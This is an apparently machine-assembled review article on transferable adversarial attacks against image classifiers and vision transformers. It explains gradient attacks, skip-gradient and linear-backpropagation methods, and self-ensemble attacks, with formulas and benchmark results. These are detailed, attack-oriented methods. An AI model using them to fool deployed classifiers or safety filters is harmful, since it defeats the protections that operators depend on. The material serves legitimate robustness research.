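# Transferable adversarial attacks: architecture-specific methods and general principles

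## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and what counts as a generic method

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which changing the pixels of a panda photograph by an amount no viewer would notice made the image classifier GoogLeNet change its label from "panda" to "gibbon".

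Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had reported the effect a year earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that the altered images often fooled other networks, including networks trained on different data. In one test on handwritten digits, images built to defeat a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each caused a 20.3% error rate in a smaller network with two hidden layers of 100. Random noise of larger average size caused no errors in the smaller network.

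Researchers call this carry-over transferability. It matters for security because an attacker can build the example on a surrogate model, one they hold and can compute with, and then submit it to a target model they have never examined. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, count more than a hundred published methods for making such examples transfer more often. Many of these methods exploit something specific, such as the shortcuts inside a residual network or the fact that images can be resized. Others borrow general ideas from deep learning. Researchers have not settled how far the general methods can replace the specific ones, partly because the literature has no agreed test for which methods are general.

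### What a budget of 16/255 allows

A digital photograph stores each pixel as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. Software usually divides them by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1. A perturbation budget of ε = 16/255 lets the attacker move each number up or down by at most 16 levels, about 6% of the full range. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 104 to 136. A value of 250 can rise only to 255, because, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, attacks clip their output to valid pixel values. The limit applies to each number separately:

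$$\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here x is the clean image and x^adv is the altered one. The attacker may change every one of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels by the full amount allowed.

An attack can succeed with far less than sixteen levels. The panda example needed a change of about one level, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A linear model illustrates why such a small change can be enough. It scores an image by the sum w·x, with one weight for each input number, so adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If the attacker gives every element of η the size ε and the same sign as its weight, every term raises the score, and the total increase is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With ε equal to one level (1/255) and 150,528 inputs, the increase is about 590 times the average size of a weight.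 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks, although not linear, behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

Most recent transfer studies on images use a perturbation budget of ε = 16/255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that transfer rises with ε for every attack they tried, so results at different budgets are not comparable.

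### What the attacker can reach

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target model's parameters and gradients. In a query-based attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the target and read either the score for each class (a score-based attack) or just the predicted label (a decision-based attack). The attacker therefore has to search by trial and error, often with a very large number of queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker creates the example without contacting the target, by running a white-box attack on the surrogate, and hopes that the example also fools the target.

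Attackers may also have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "gibbon" for the panda image. Targeted attacks are harder, and the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows them 300 steps, compared with 10 for untargeted attacks.

### The basic attacks as formulas

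Nearly every transfer method modifies one of a few gradient attacks. The loss J(x, y) grows as the model assigns less probability to the true label y. Its gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the input x. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one pass, working layer by layer from the output back to the input.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

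$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Each number in the input goes up by ε if that raises the loss and down by ε if it does not. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method was designed to be fast and does not necessarily find the best perturbation. A targeted attack replaces y with the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents both versions.

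The iterated form (I-FGSM) takes T smaller steps of size α, commonly ε/T, and computes a fresh gradient each time:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

If a number moves more than ε from its original value, clipping sets it back to the ε limit. With a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, each step moves a number by 1.6 levels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that has the same update rule but starts from a random point inside the budget.

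Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running sum of past gradients, which steadies the direction of travel. Their method, MI-FGSM, is

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

with g₀ = 0. The division by the gradient's L1 norm (the sum of its absolute values) keeps one step with an unusually large gradient from swamping the rest. The decay factor μ sets how much of the past survives, and 1 is a common choice. With μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM.

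### Success rate, and why iteration hurts transfer

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. For a set A of examples and a target f,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big)$$

where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. A second definition is in circulation. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, count only the examples that already fool the surrogate and ask what fraction of those also fool the target. The choice can change a conclusion, and it does so for the best-known fact about iterated attacks.

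I-FGSM almost always fools its own surrogate but transfers poorly to other models. In the 2026 benchmark, it fools its ResNet-50 surrogate 99.6% of the time and other undefended models between 7.5% and 36.5% of the time. Dong and colleagues explain the pattern by analogy with fitting a curve to data. FGSM takes a single large step, which assumes that the loss is linear all the way to the edge of the budget. Because the loss isn't linear over that distance, FGSM "underfits" the surrogate and often fails to fool even that model. I-FGSM greedily adjusts its direction at every step and ends in a local maximum that depends heavily on the surrogate's particular parameters, so it "overfits". Kurakin and colleagues had suggested the same thing a year earlier as a possible explanation, but had not studied it further.

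The size of the penalty depends on which examples are counted. Kurakin and colleagues attacked four networks of the Inception family, a line of convolutional classifiers, and reported results under both definitions. Averaged over the twelve pairs of surrogate and target, FGSM transferred better than the iterated attack by about 15 percentage points when they counted only examples that fooled the surrogate, but by under 5 points when they counted every example. Filtering favours FGSM because it fails on the more resistant images, which are then excluded from its score. The unfiltered count is also flawed, because it includes images that the target misclassifies without any attack, roughly a fifth of all images for these networks.

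Iterative attacks don't always transfer worse than single-step ones. In Dong and colleagues' tests on four undefended networks, I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM in ten of twelve pairs and better in two. MI-FGSM transferred better than both in all twelve, while still fooling its own surrogate at least 98.5% of the time. An attack can therefore be strong on the surrogate and still transfer well, so an explanation based on overfitting has to concern how the attack increases the surrogate's loss rather than how high the loss gets.

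On two datasets of small images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image. The runs ended at many different perturbations, roughly at right angles to one another, with almost the same loss. If large image classifiers behave likewise, an attacker can find many perturbations that work equally well on the surrogate, but needs information other than the surrogate's loss to tell which of them will transfer.

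The unit for comparing methods is the transfer gain, the rise in success rate on a target over a plain attack made on the same surrogate. This gain depends on which attack counts as plain. With Inception v3 as surrogate and Inception v4 as target, FGSM succeeded 28.2% of the time in Dong and colleagues' tests, I-FGSM 22.8% and MI-FGSM 48.8%. The gain from momentum is therefore 26.0 points over I-FGSM but 20.6 over FGSM. Many later methods build on MI-FGSM, so their gains mean little unless MI-FGSM is also the baseline.

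### Three architectures

A convolutional network passes small filters across the image. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position and produces a map of where its pattern occurs. In the first layer, the pattern may be an edge or a patch of colour. Later layers apply filters to those maps, which get smaller deeper in the network. The last layer gives one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. VGG-16 is a plain chain of such layers with no shortcuts between them, so it is a useful control for methods that need shortcuts.

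A residual network, or ResNet, adds shortcuts. Its blocks compute

$$z_{l+1} = z_l + F_l(z_l)$$

where z_l is the input to block l and F_l stands for the layers inside it, the residual module. The first term is the skip connection, which carries the block's input forward unchanged. On the way back, the gradient at each block picks up a factor of 1 + ∂F_l/∂z_l, with the 1 coming from the skip connection and the derivative from the residual module. Ordinary backpropagation adds the two contributions as they stand. An attacker can edit the backward pass and weight them differently, but only in a network where both exist.

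A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the model adds an extra token that the classifier uses to predict the image's class. For each token, an attention step in every layer computes weights over all the tokens and uses them to form a weighted sum of the tokens' contents. A small network then processes each token separately. Skip connections bypass both steps, so needing them does not limit a method to ResNets. Hybrids such as Visformer combine convolutional layers with attention.

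### Sorting methods by what they assume

Existing surveys sort methods by the part of the attack they alter. Gu and colleagues divide methods that directly optimise a perturbation into four groups, according to whether they change the data, the optimiser, the loss or the model. The 2026 benchmark has six classes. These schemes help readers navigate the literature, but they do not show whether a method will still run on a different network or on data other than images, which depends on what the method must assume.

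- An architecture-specific method needs a particular component inside the surrogate. Re-weighting the gradient through skip connections is one example, and on VGG-16 the instruction has no meaning.
- An input-specific method needs a particular kind of data. Random resizing and padding works with any image classifier, but nobody can resize a row of blood-test results.
- A generic method needs only a surrogate that one can differentiate and a loss. MI-FGSM qualifies.

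The test in each case is whether the method's instructions still make sense after replacing first the network and then the data. Whether the method still helps can only be determined by measurement. Attacking several surrogates at once passes the test. Dong and colleagues average the logits of several networks and run MI-FGSM on the result, which needs more memory but no special component. Even generic methods assume that inputs can change by small amounts, which is true of pixels but not of words, so an attacker on a language model has to work around that.

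### A hard case: noise inside the network

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation*, describe a method, FAUG, that strains these definitions. It picks one internal layer of the surrogate, adds fresh random noise to that layer's output at each step, and runs MI-FGSM on the noisy network:

$$\hat{f}^{\,i} = f^{\,i} + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma)$$

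Here f^i is the output of layer i and σ is the strength of the noise. Any deep network has layers, so the method does not require a particular architecture. Averaged over eight surrogates, four convolutional and four transformer-based, its success rate on the other models was 59.96%, compared with 52.39% for MI-FGSM alone, and it added almost no computation.

The choice of layer turns out to matter a great deal, however. With Visformer-S as surrogate, noise at the best of six layers gave an average success rate of 74.24% and noise at the worst gave 37.04%. MI-FGSM without noise gets 63.79% from the same surrogate, so an attacker who picks the wrong layer loses almost 27 points by using the method at all. ResNet-50 was more forgiving, with a range from 46.57% to 61.87% around a baseline of 55.57%. The best strength of noise differed between the two as well. (The main comparison reports 71.06%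 for Visformer-S with what appear to be the same settings, so differences of two or three points here deserve little weight.)

Wang and colleagues chose the layer by the attack's success rate on the black-box models, which the attack is supposed to work without access to. A real attacker would not have that score and would have to tune on stand-in models, hoping that the best setting for them is also the best for the target.

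FAUG still counts as generic if the definition is based on components. If a method were instead called specific whenever its settings depend on the model, hardly any method would be generic, since step sizes and decay factors also have to be chosen. FAUG does need much more tuning than MI-FGSM, however. The same study ran MI-FGSM with μ = 1 on all eight surrogates, while FAUG needed its own layer and noise strength for each. It seems better to apply the component definition strictly and report how much tuning a method needs next to its gain, because a generic method is less attractive if it needs a search for every new surrogate.

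### The dispute

FAUG's results support two readings. The first is that the noise works by smoothing the loss. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) proves that adding Gaussian noise to a model's inputs makes the gradient of the averaged loss change more slowly, and more so as the noise grows. On this argument, steadier gradients should carry fewer of the surrogate's peculiarities. The proof covers noise on the input, so extending it to hidden layers takes a further step, but the idea is not tied to any architectural component. The second reading is that the noise's effect depends on how the network is built, since results vary by 37 points between layers of a single network and smoothing alone does not predict which layer will work. On this reading, an attacker who ignores the architecture loses most of the benefit.

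The wider disagreement is similar. One side holds that the surrogate's structure carries information that a general method misses. For example, a skip connection splits the gradient into two parts, and if one part transfers better, an attacker who treats the gradient as a single vector cannot favour it. The other side holds that architecture-specific and input-specific methods are special cases of a few general ideas: averaging over models or nearby inputs, smoothing the gradient, and preferring regions where the loss is high throughout. If so, an attacker could get the same effect on any network by applying the idea directly, without relying on a particular component.

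The second position combines an explanatory claim, that skip-connection methods work because they smooth or average, with a practical claim, that an attacker could drop them and lose nothing. People often conflate the two, but the explanatory claim could be true and the practical one false if using a network's structure happens to be the least computationally intensive way to choose what to average over. Testing the practical claim requires comparing the methods with the same surrogate, targets, budget and amount of computation, first on the architecture for which the specific method was designed and then on one that lacks the component. Computation must be equal because a generic method might match the specific method's success rate only by computing twenty times as many gradients.

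## The case for using structure: skip connections and altered backpropagation

An attacker controls their copy of the surrogate, so they can change how backpropagation runs on it. Several methods leave the forward pass unchanged and alter the backward pass, so that the attack follows a direction that differs from the surrogate's true gradient. The true gradient gives the direction in which an infinitesimal change raises the surrogate's loss fastest, but the attacker wants a change of up to 16 levels that raises another network's loss. If part of the gradient reflects features that many networks share and part reflects quirks of the surrogate, the attacker gains by favouring the shared part, and may be able to use the architecture to find it.

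### The Skip Gradient Method

Residual networks are an obvious place to look, because every block already splits the gradient in two. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, built the Skip Gradient Method (SGM) on that split. In a network of L blocks, the chain rule multiplies the blocks' factors of 1 + ∂F_l/∂z_l together, from the last block back to the first:

$$\nabla_x J = \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_L}\prod_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(1 + \frac{\partial F_l}{\partial z_l}\right)\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}$$

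SGM puts a decay factor γ, greater than 0 and at most 1, in front of each module's derivative:

$$\tilde{\nabla}_x J = \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_L}\prod_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{\partial F_l}{\partial z_l}\right)\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}$$

The attacker then uses the modified gradient in PGD, MI-FGSM or any other gradient-based attack. The change adds one multiplication each time the gradient passes back through a residual module, so it needs almost no extra computation.

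Reducing γ shifts the gradient toward the skip connections. Multiplying out the brackets for three blocks gives eight products, one for each route the gradient can take, since at every block it goes through either the skip connection or the module. Suppose for simplicity that each module's derivative is 1. With γ = 1, the total is 2³ = 8 and each route contributes 1, or 12.5%. With γ = 0.5, the total is 1.5³ = 3.375. The route that uses only skip connections still contributes 1, so its share rises to about 30%. The route through all three modules contributes 0.5³ = 0.125, so its share falls to under 4%.

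A route through k modules therefore has weight γᵏ, and longer routes are weakened more. Under the same simplification, the average route passes through Lγ/(1 + γ) modules. ResNet-152 has 50 blocks, so its average falls from 25 modules at γ = 1 to about 8 at γ = 0.2, the value Wu and colleagues used for iterated attacks on ResNets.

In the one-dimensional example the decay would not change the attack, because these attacks keep only the gradient's sign, and 3.375 has the same sign as 8. The decay matters in a real network because the contributions from different routes can have opposite signs. If the skip connections contribute +1 to a pixel's gradient and the modules contribute −1.5, the true gradient is −0.5 and the attack lowers the pixel's value. With γ = 0.5 the sum is +0.25 and the attack raises it.

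### What the 2020 experiments found

The idea came from a small experiment in which Wu and colleagues used I-FGSM to attack ResNet-18 on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and tested the results on VGG-19, a plain chain of layers. At each of the last three blocks, they chose whether the gradient went back through the skip connection or through the module. The success rate on VGG-19 rose from 52.52% to 62.10% when the gradient skipped the last two modules. In an extended version of the work, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) note that success falls if the whole gradient goes through skip connections, because it then carries too little information about the input. The method therefore uses a decay factor to reduce the gradient through the modules instead of removing it.

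The main comparison in the 2020 paper used two surrogates, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201. (A DenseNet passes each layer's output to all later layers in its block, which gives it far more shortcuts than a ResNet.) These are the average success rates on six other undefended networks, with ten steps and ε = 16/255:

| Attack | From ResNet-152 | From DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.1% | 41.8% |
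| MI-FGSM | 54.9% | 63.4% |
| Random resizing and padding | 59.0% | 63.9% |
| PGD with SGM | 62.4% | 70.1% |
| MI-FGSM with SGM | not reported | 79.8% |

SGM looks most impressive against PGD, which it beats by about 30 points from either surrogate. Its lead over MI-FGSM is only about 7 points. But adding SGM to MI-FGSM on DenseNet-201 gained 16.4 points, so the decay factor does something that momentum doesn't. The decay gained much less with FGSM's single step, between 1 and 6 points from ResNet-152. That would fit the overfitting account of iterated attacks if an attack picks up the surrogate's peculiarities in the residual modules, although the experiment did not test this.

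Wu and colleagues also argue that examples transfer better when the surrogate has more skip connections. With Inception v3 as target and γ = 0.5, SGM added 5.7 points to PGD on ResNet-18, 18.3 on ResNet-152 and 29.5 on DenseNet-201. But the gain doesn't always rise with the number of skip connections. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both have 16 blocks, yet ResNet-34 gained 19.1 points and ResNet-50 gained 13.9. ResNet-152 has three times as many blocks as ResNet-34 and gained slightly less. The networks also differ in depth and module design, so the number of skip connections can't fully explain the gains.

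They argue that the method works because skip connections preserve low-level features, such as edges and textures, which different networks learn in similar forms. Later modules add features that depend more on the particular network. Decaying the modules steers the attack towards the shared features, but decaying them too far removes the information about the class, which would explain why success peaks at an intermediate γ. This is plausible, but neither paper measures whether the perturbations that transfer act on low-level features. Wang and colleagues add slightly different evidence. On four images, maps of the regions that influence a DenseNet-121 spread from small patches to more of the picture as γ falls. They conclude that SGM makes the perturbation more "global", but global features are not necessarily low-level.

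The best γ depends mainly on the surrogate (about 0.2 for ResNets and 0.5 for DenseNets) and changes little from one target to another. An attacker can therefore tune γ against a second model they have and expect the value to work for the unseen target. This makes γ far easier to set than FAUG's layer and noise strength, which Wang, Yao and colleagues chose from the black-box results.

### Letting the gradient through inactive units

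An attack can also alter the backward pass at the activation functions, which does not require skip connections. Most convolutional networks apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, after each weighted sum. ReLU outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so its derivative is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones. A unit whose sum is −0.01 therefore passes no gradient back, even though a tiny change to the image could make the sum positive.

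Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, started from Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples transfer because networks behave almost linearly. If that is right, a more linear surrogate should produce more transferable examples. They first tested this by deleting the ReLUs from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. This reduced the network's accuracy, but with ε = 0.03 (nearly 8/255), I-FGSM's success rate on a wide ResNet rose from 64.3% to 76.7%. A well-chosen amount of retraining raised the success rate to 91.4%, but further retraining made the examples transfer less well.

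Linear backpropagation (LinBP) gets the benefit without damaging the network. It runs the forward pass normally, ReLUs included, and ignores them on the way back from layer k onwards:

$$\tilde{\nabla}_x J = \frac{\partial J}{\partial f}\,W_d \cdots W_{k+1}W_k\,\frac{\partial z_h}{\partial x}$$

Here f is the network's output, W_k to W_d are the weights of the later layers, and z_h is the input to layer k. In the true gradient, a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones sits between each pair of successive weight matrices and marks which units were active. LinBP drops these diagonal matrices. From the same VGG-19, LinBP reached 91.6% on the wide ResNet without retraining.

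It also made FGSM stronger on the surrogate itself, from 66.7% to 92.5%. So even an attacker targeting only the surrogate can do better by departing from the true gradient, at least when taking a single large step.

In residual networks, dropping the zeros makes each module's derivative larger while the skip connection's stays at 1. This shifts weight towards the modules, the opposite of what SGM does. To correct this, Guo and colleagues multiply each module's linearised derivative by a factor α, the size of its true derivative divided by the size of the linearised one. This keeps the module's contribution at its original size and changes only its direction.

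They then compared LinBP with SGM on ImageNet, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 300 steps for each method and the best of nine values for SGM's decay factor. With ε = 0.05 (about 13/255), the average success rate on five other networks was 38.6% for I-FGSM, 52.1% with SGM, 75.5% with LinBP and 78.9% with both. SGM adds 13.5 points to I-FGSM but only 3.4 to LinBP, so either much of its effect overlaps with LinBP's or the higher baseline leaves less room for improvement.

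This result counts against the view that skip connections are special, since the comparison used a residual network and the winning method does not need them. The intermediate level attack (ILA) in the same table is stronger evidence against that view. ILA takes an existing adversarial example and enlarges the change it makes to one hidden layer. It needs neither skip connections nor ReLUs, yet it reached 67.8%, almost 16 points more than SGM. It ran for 100 further steps after I-FGSM, but these are unlikely to account for so large a lead. Both LinBP and ILA require the attacker to choose a layer, and their results vary considerably with that choice.

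LinBP treats every inactive unit as if it were fully active, however far below zero its input lies. Two later methods use smoother substitutes. Zhu, Sun and Li (2022), in *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective*, proposed the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA), which replaces ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a curve without ReLU's corner at zero. It also reduces the influence of later layers, much as SGM does. Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, proposed the Backward Propagation Attack (BPA). Their reasoning is that ReLU and max-pooling cut off parts of the gradient and so weaken the link between the loss and the input. BPA keeps ReLU in the forward pass but uses the derivative of another smooth function, SiLU, on the way back. The table gives the derivative that each method uses at four inputs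 to a unit, with softplus in its simplest form:

| Input to the unit | ReLU (true) | LinBP | Softplus (IAA) | SiLU (BPA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

The smooth versions pass substantial gradient through units that are nearly active and very little through units that are far from active. BPA treats max-pooling similarly. A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each small window, and ordinary backpropagation sends the whole gradient to that value. If the two values in a window are 2.0 and 1.9, the second receives no gradient. BPA divides the gradient between them with a softmax, which at a temperature of 1 would give them about 52% and 48%.

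IAA also comes with a way to choose its settings without any target model. The premise is that networks work well near their training data and badly away from it, so a perturbation that moves an image away from the real images of its class should trouble any network. Zhu, Sun and Li score an attack by how well its direction aligns with that movement:

$$\mathrm{AAI} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left\langle \frac{\nabla_x J}{\|\nabla_x J\|_2},\; -\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)\right\rangle$$

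Here p(x | y) is the probability density of real images of class y, and a higher score means that the attack moves the image faster into regions where such images are rare. This density is unknown, but Wang and colleagues show that integration by parts turns the average into a quantity that depends only on the attack's direction and how that direction changes from point to point, plus a constant that is the same for every attack. An attacker can therefore rank settings using only the surrogate and ordinary images.

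### From skip connections to path lengths

The extended SGM paper makes the strongest argument for structure because it now attributes transferability to path length instead of to skip connections themselves. Gradients reach the input by paths of different lengths, and the paper argues that the shorter paths transfer better. A skip connection is one way for a network to have short paths.

Transformers need little adjustment. Each layer has an attention module A and a small network M, each with its own skip connection, so SGM gives the layer the factor

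$$\left(1+\gamma\frac{\partial M}{\partial z'}\right)\left(1+\gamma\frac{\partial A}{\partial z}\right) = 1 + \gamma\frac{\partial A}{\partial z} + \gamma\frac{\partial M}{\partial z'} + \gamma^2\frac{\partial M}{\partial z'}\frac{\partial A}{\partial z}$$

where z is the layer's input and z′ is the result after attention. The part of the gradient that avoids both modules keeps its full weight, the parts through one module get γ, and the part through both gets γ². Language models consist of similar layers, and Wang and colleagues apply the decay to them too.

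Inception v3 has no skip connections. A typical block sends its input through four parallel branches: a single convolution, a pooling step followed by a convolution, a chain of two convolutions and a chain of three. The gradients of the branches add up at the shared input. The extended method multiplies by γ at every convolution and leaves pooling alone:

$$\gamma\frac{\partial P_1}{\partial z} + \gamma\frac{\partial P_2}{\partial z} + \gamma^2\frac{\partial P_3}{\partial z} + \gamma^3\frac{\partial P_4}{\partial z}$$

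With γ = 0.6, the weights are 0.6, 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216. The gradient's overall scale doesn't affect the attack, so only the ratios between weights matter. The longest branch has 36% of the weight of the shortest.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by adding it to 35 existing attacks. One of these attacks, SMI-FRSM, samples points near the input and rescales the gradient.

 

The table gives its average success rate on ten targets, seven of them convolutional and three transformers or hybrids, with ten steps, ε = 16/255 and γ = 0.6 throughout. The middle column is a rival edit to the backward pass, which masks parameters that seem unimportant:

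| Surrogate | SMI-FRSM alone | With parameter masking | With SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 55.3% | 61.9% |
| ViT-B | 23.0% | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Inception v3 | 36.6% | 24.5% | 47.4% |

SGM gained about as much on Inception v3, which has no skip connections, as on ResNet-50, but only a third as much on ViT-B, which has two skip connections in every layer. These figures favour the path-length account over the original one. Editing the backward pass also does not always help, since parameter masking lost 12 points on Inception v3.

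In a further test on Inception v3, Wang and colleagues decayed the longest branch of each block only once, and PGD's success rate on VGG-16 stayed at about 29%, the same as without decay. Decaying at every convolution raised it to 45.4%. The two versions differ in the total strength of the decay as well as its distribution, so the test supports the rule but doesn't isolate its effect.

The transformer results fit the rule less well. On ViT-B, decaying only the small networks M did not improve transfer. Results were very sensitive to the decay on attention, and removing the attention gradient did worse than the plain attack. Path length alone would predict some benefit from decaying either kind of module. Wang and colleagues suggest that attention picks up more model-specific features. If so, an attacker has to know what a module does as well as how many lie on a path.

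SGM can improve attacks that already average over several surrogates, the best-known general remedy for overfitting to one of them. When Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and Inception v3 together, SGM raised PGD's success rate on SENet-154, another convolutional network, from 52.3% to 68.0%. SGM also helped with targeted attacks, which have more room for improvement. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raised one such attack's success rate on VGG-16 from 37.9% to 63.5%. However, the gains were between 1 and 3 points against a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples.

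### How far the theory reaches

For a theoretical explanation, Wang and colleagues return to the alignment score from IAA. They prove that, under certain conditions, some γ below 1 gives the attack a score at least as high as the ordinary gradient's. If higher alignment means better transfer, SGM should help.

The proof applies only to a single residual block with two input numbers and two classes, a hinge loss, and a module whose first and second derivatives satisfy particular bounds. It shows that the ordinary gradient's score is at most zero, while the score approaches zero as γ does. A small enough γ therefore always qualifies, but this does not explain why ResNet-50 does best near 0.2 or Inception v3 near 0.6, or why removing the modules' gradient entirely makes a real attack worse. Wang and colleagues call the proof one type of explanation in a specific setting, and the case for SGM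 rests on its experimental results.

### A surrogate with only one path

If SGM works by favouring short paths, it should have no effect on a network with only one path, and this is true of VGG. Every part of the gradient passes through every layer, so decaying it by γ at each of n layers multiplies the whole gradient by γⁿ. Because γⁿ is a positive constant, the sign of each element stays the same, and the attack produces the same adversarial example as it would without the decay. Adding momentum does not change this, because MI-FGSM divides the gradient by its size at every step.

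The limitation applies only to the surrogate, though, which the attacker chooses. The target can have any structure. In the 2020 experiments, adversarial examples crafted on ResNet-152 fooled VGG-19 79.9% of the time using PGD with SGM, compared with 45.0% using PGD alone. An attacker who can download a ResNet has little reason to start from a VGG, so the limitation matters mainly when no suitable multi-path model exists for the data.

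A single-path network still has activation functions that an attacker can alter. Guo and colleagues used VGG-19 as the surrogate on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.05, and LinBP raised the average success rate on five other networks from 71.2% with I-FGSM to 92.8%. This result answers the objection for altered backpropagation in general, but it is weaker support for the claim that an attacker needs the surrogate's structure, because ILA reached 90.3% from the same VGG-19 by working on the output of one hidden layer, which any deep network has.

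## The case for using structure: vision transformers

Plain attacks on early vision transformers produced adversarial examples that transferred poorly, and larger transformers were no better as surrogates than small ones. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues measured this in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021), using DeiT, a family of vision transformers in three sizes. They ran MI-FGSM with ten steps and ε = 16/255 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Examples from the largest DeiT, with 86 million parameters, fooled ResNet-152 44.7% of the time, compared with 45.6% for examples from the smallest, with 5 million, and 47.0% for examples from VGG-19. Examples from the largest DeiT also fooled ViT-L, a large transformer, about six percentage points less often than those from the smallest.

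Naseer and colleagues attributed the poor transfer of attacks from strong transformers to the attack method rather than to the features these models learn. A plain attack uses only the transformer's final prediction, not the class information that builds up in earlier blocks. They and several later groups therefore designed attacks around tokens and attention. Most of these attacks also include operations that would work on other networks, so their total gains overstate what the transformer's structure contributes.

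### A classifier at every block

A transformer's extra token for classification, the class token, keeps the same length through every block, but the classifier normally reads it only after the last one. Naseer and colleagues apply the same classifier after each block and attack all the resulting predictions together. If f_i is block i and g is the classifier, the prediction after block k and the attacker's objective are

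$$F_k(x) = g(f_k(\cdots f_1(x))), \qquad \max_{x^{adv}} \sum_{k=1}^{n} J(F_k(x^{adv}), y)$$

The self-ensemble method treats a transformer with 12 blocks as 12 classifiers. The proposed rationale is that an attack on the last prediction disturbs the earlier class tokens only indirectly, so the perturbation misses features that other models may share.

The classifier was trained only on the class token from the last block, so in the DeiT models its predictions from the first six blocks are almost never right. Naseer and colleagues correct this with token refinement, which adds a small module after each block. The module arranges the 196 patch tokens in their original 14 by 14 grid, runs a convolutional block over them and averages the result into one vector. It passes the class token through a linear layer, adds the two vectors and feeds the sum to the existing classifier. Only these modules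 are trained, and one pass over the ImageNet training set takes less than a day on a single GPU.

These are the success rates on ResNet-152 with MI-FGSM as the underlying attack:

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | Self-ensemble | Self-ensemble with refined tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (5 million parameters) | 45.6% | 45.6% | 54.0% |
| DeiT-S (22 million) | 45.1% | 49.5% | 61.7% |
| DeiT-B (86 million) | 44.7% | 54.3% | 70.2% |

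With refined tokens, the largest model becomes the best surrogate, which supports the view that the problem was the attack. The examples also transferred to DETR, a transformer built for a different task, locating objects in photographs. Its average precision fell from 38.5 on clean images to 22.9 with MI-FGSM from DeiT-B, and to 16.9 with the refined version.

However, the plain attack must have other weaknesses besides neglecting the class tokens. Random resizing and padding, which is unrelated to tokens, raised the success rate of attacks from DeiT-T on ResNet-152 from 45.6% to 68.3%, a far larger gain than token refinement gave. With DeiT-B as the source, it gave 59.1%, and combining it with refined tokens gave 84.9%.

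Attacking DeiT-B alone with the refined self-ensemble worked better than running MI-FGSM on all three DeiTs together for six of the seven targets that both experiments included. One of the six was ResNet-152, which the three-model attack fooled 62.6% of the time. The three DeiTs are similar, so a more varied ensemble might have done better. Refinement made the attack on DeiT-B about 70% slower, while the unrefined self-ensemble took almost no extra time.

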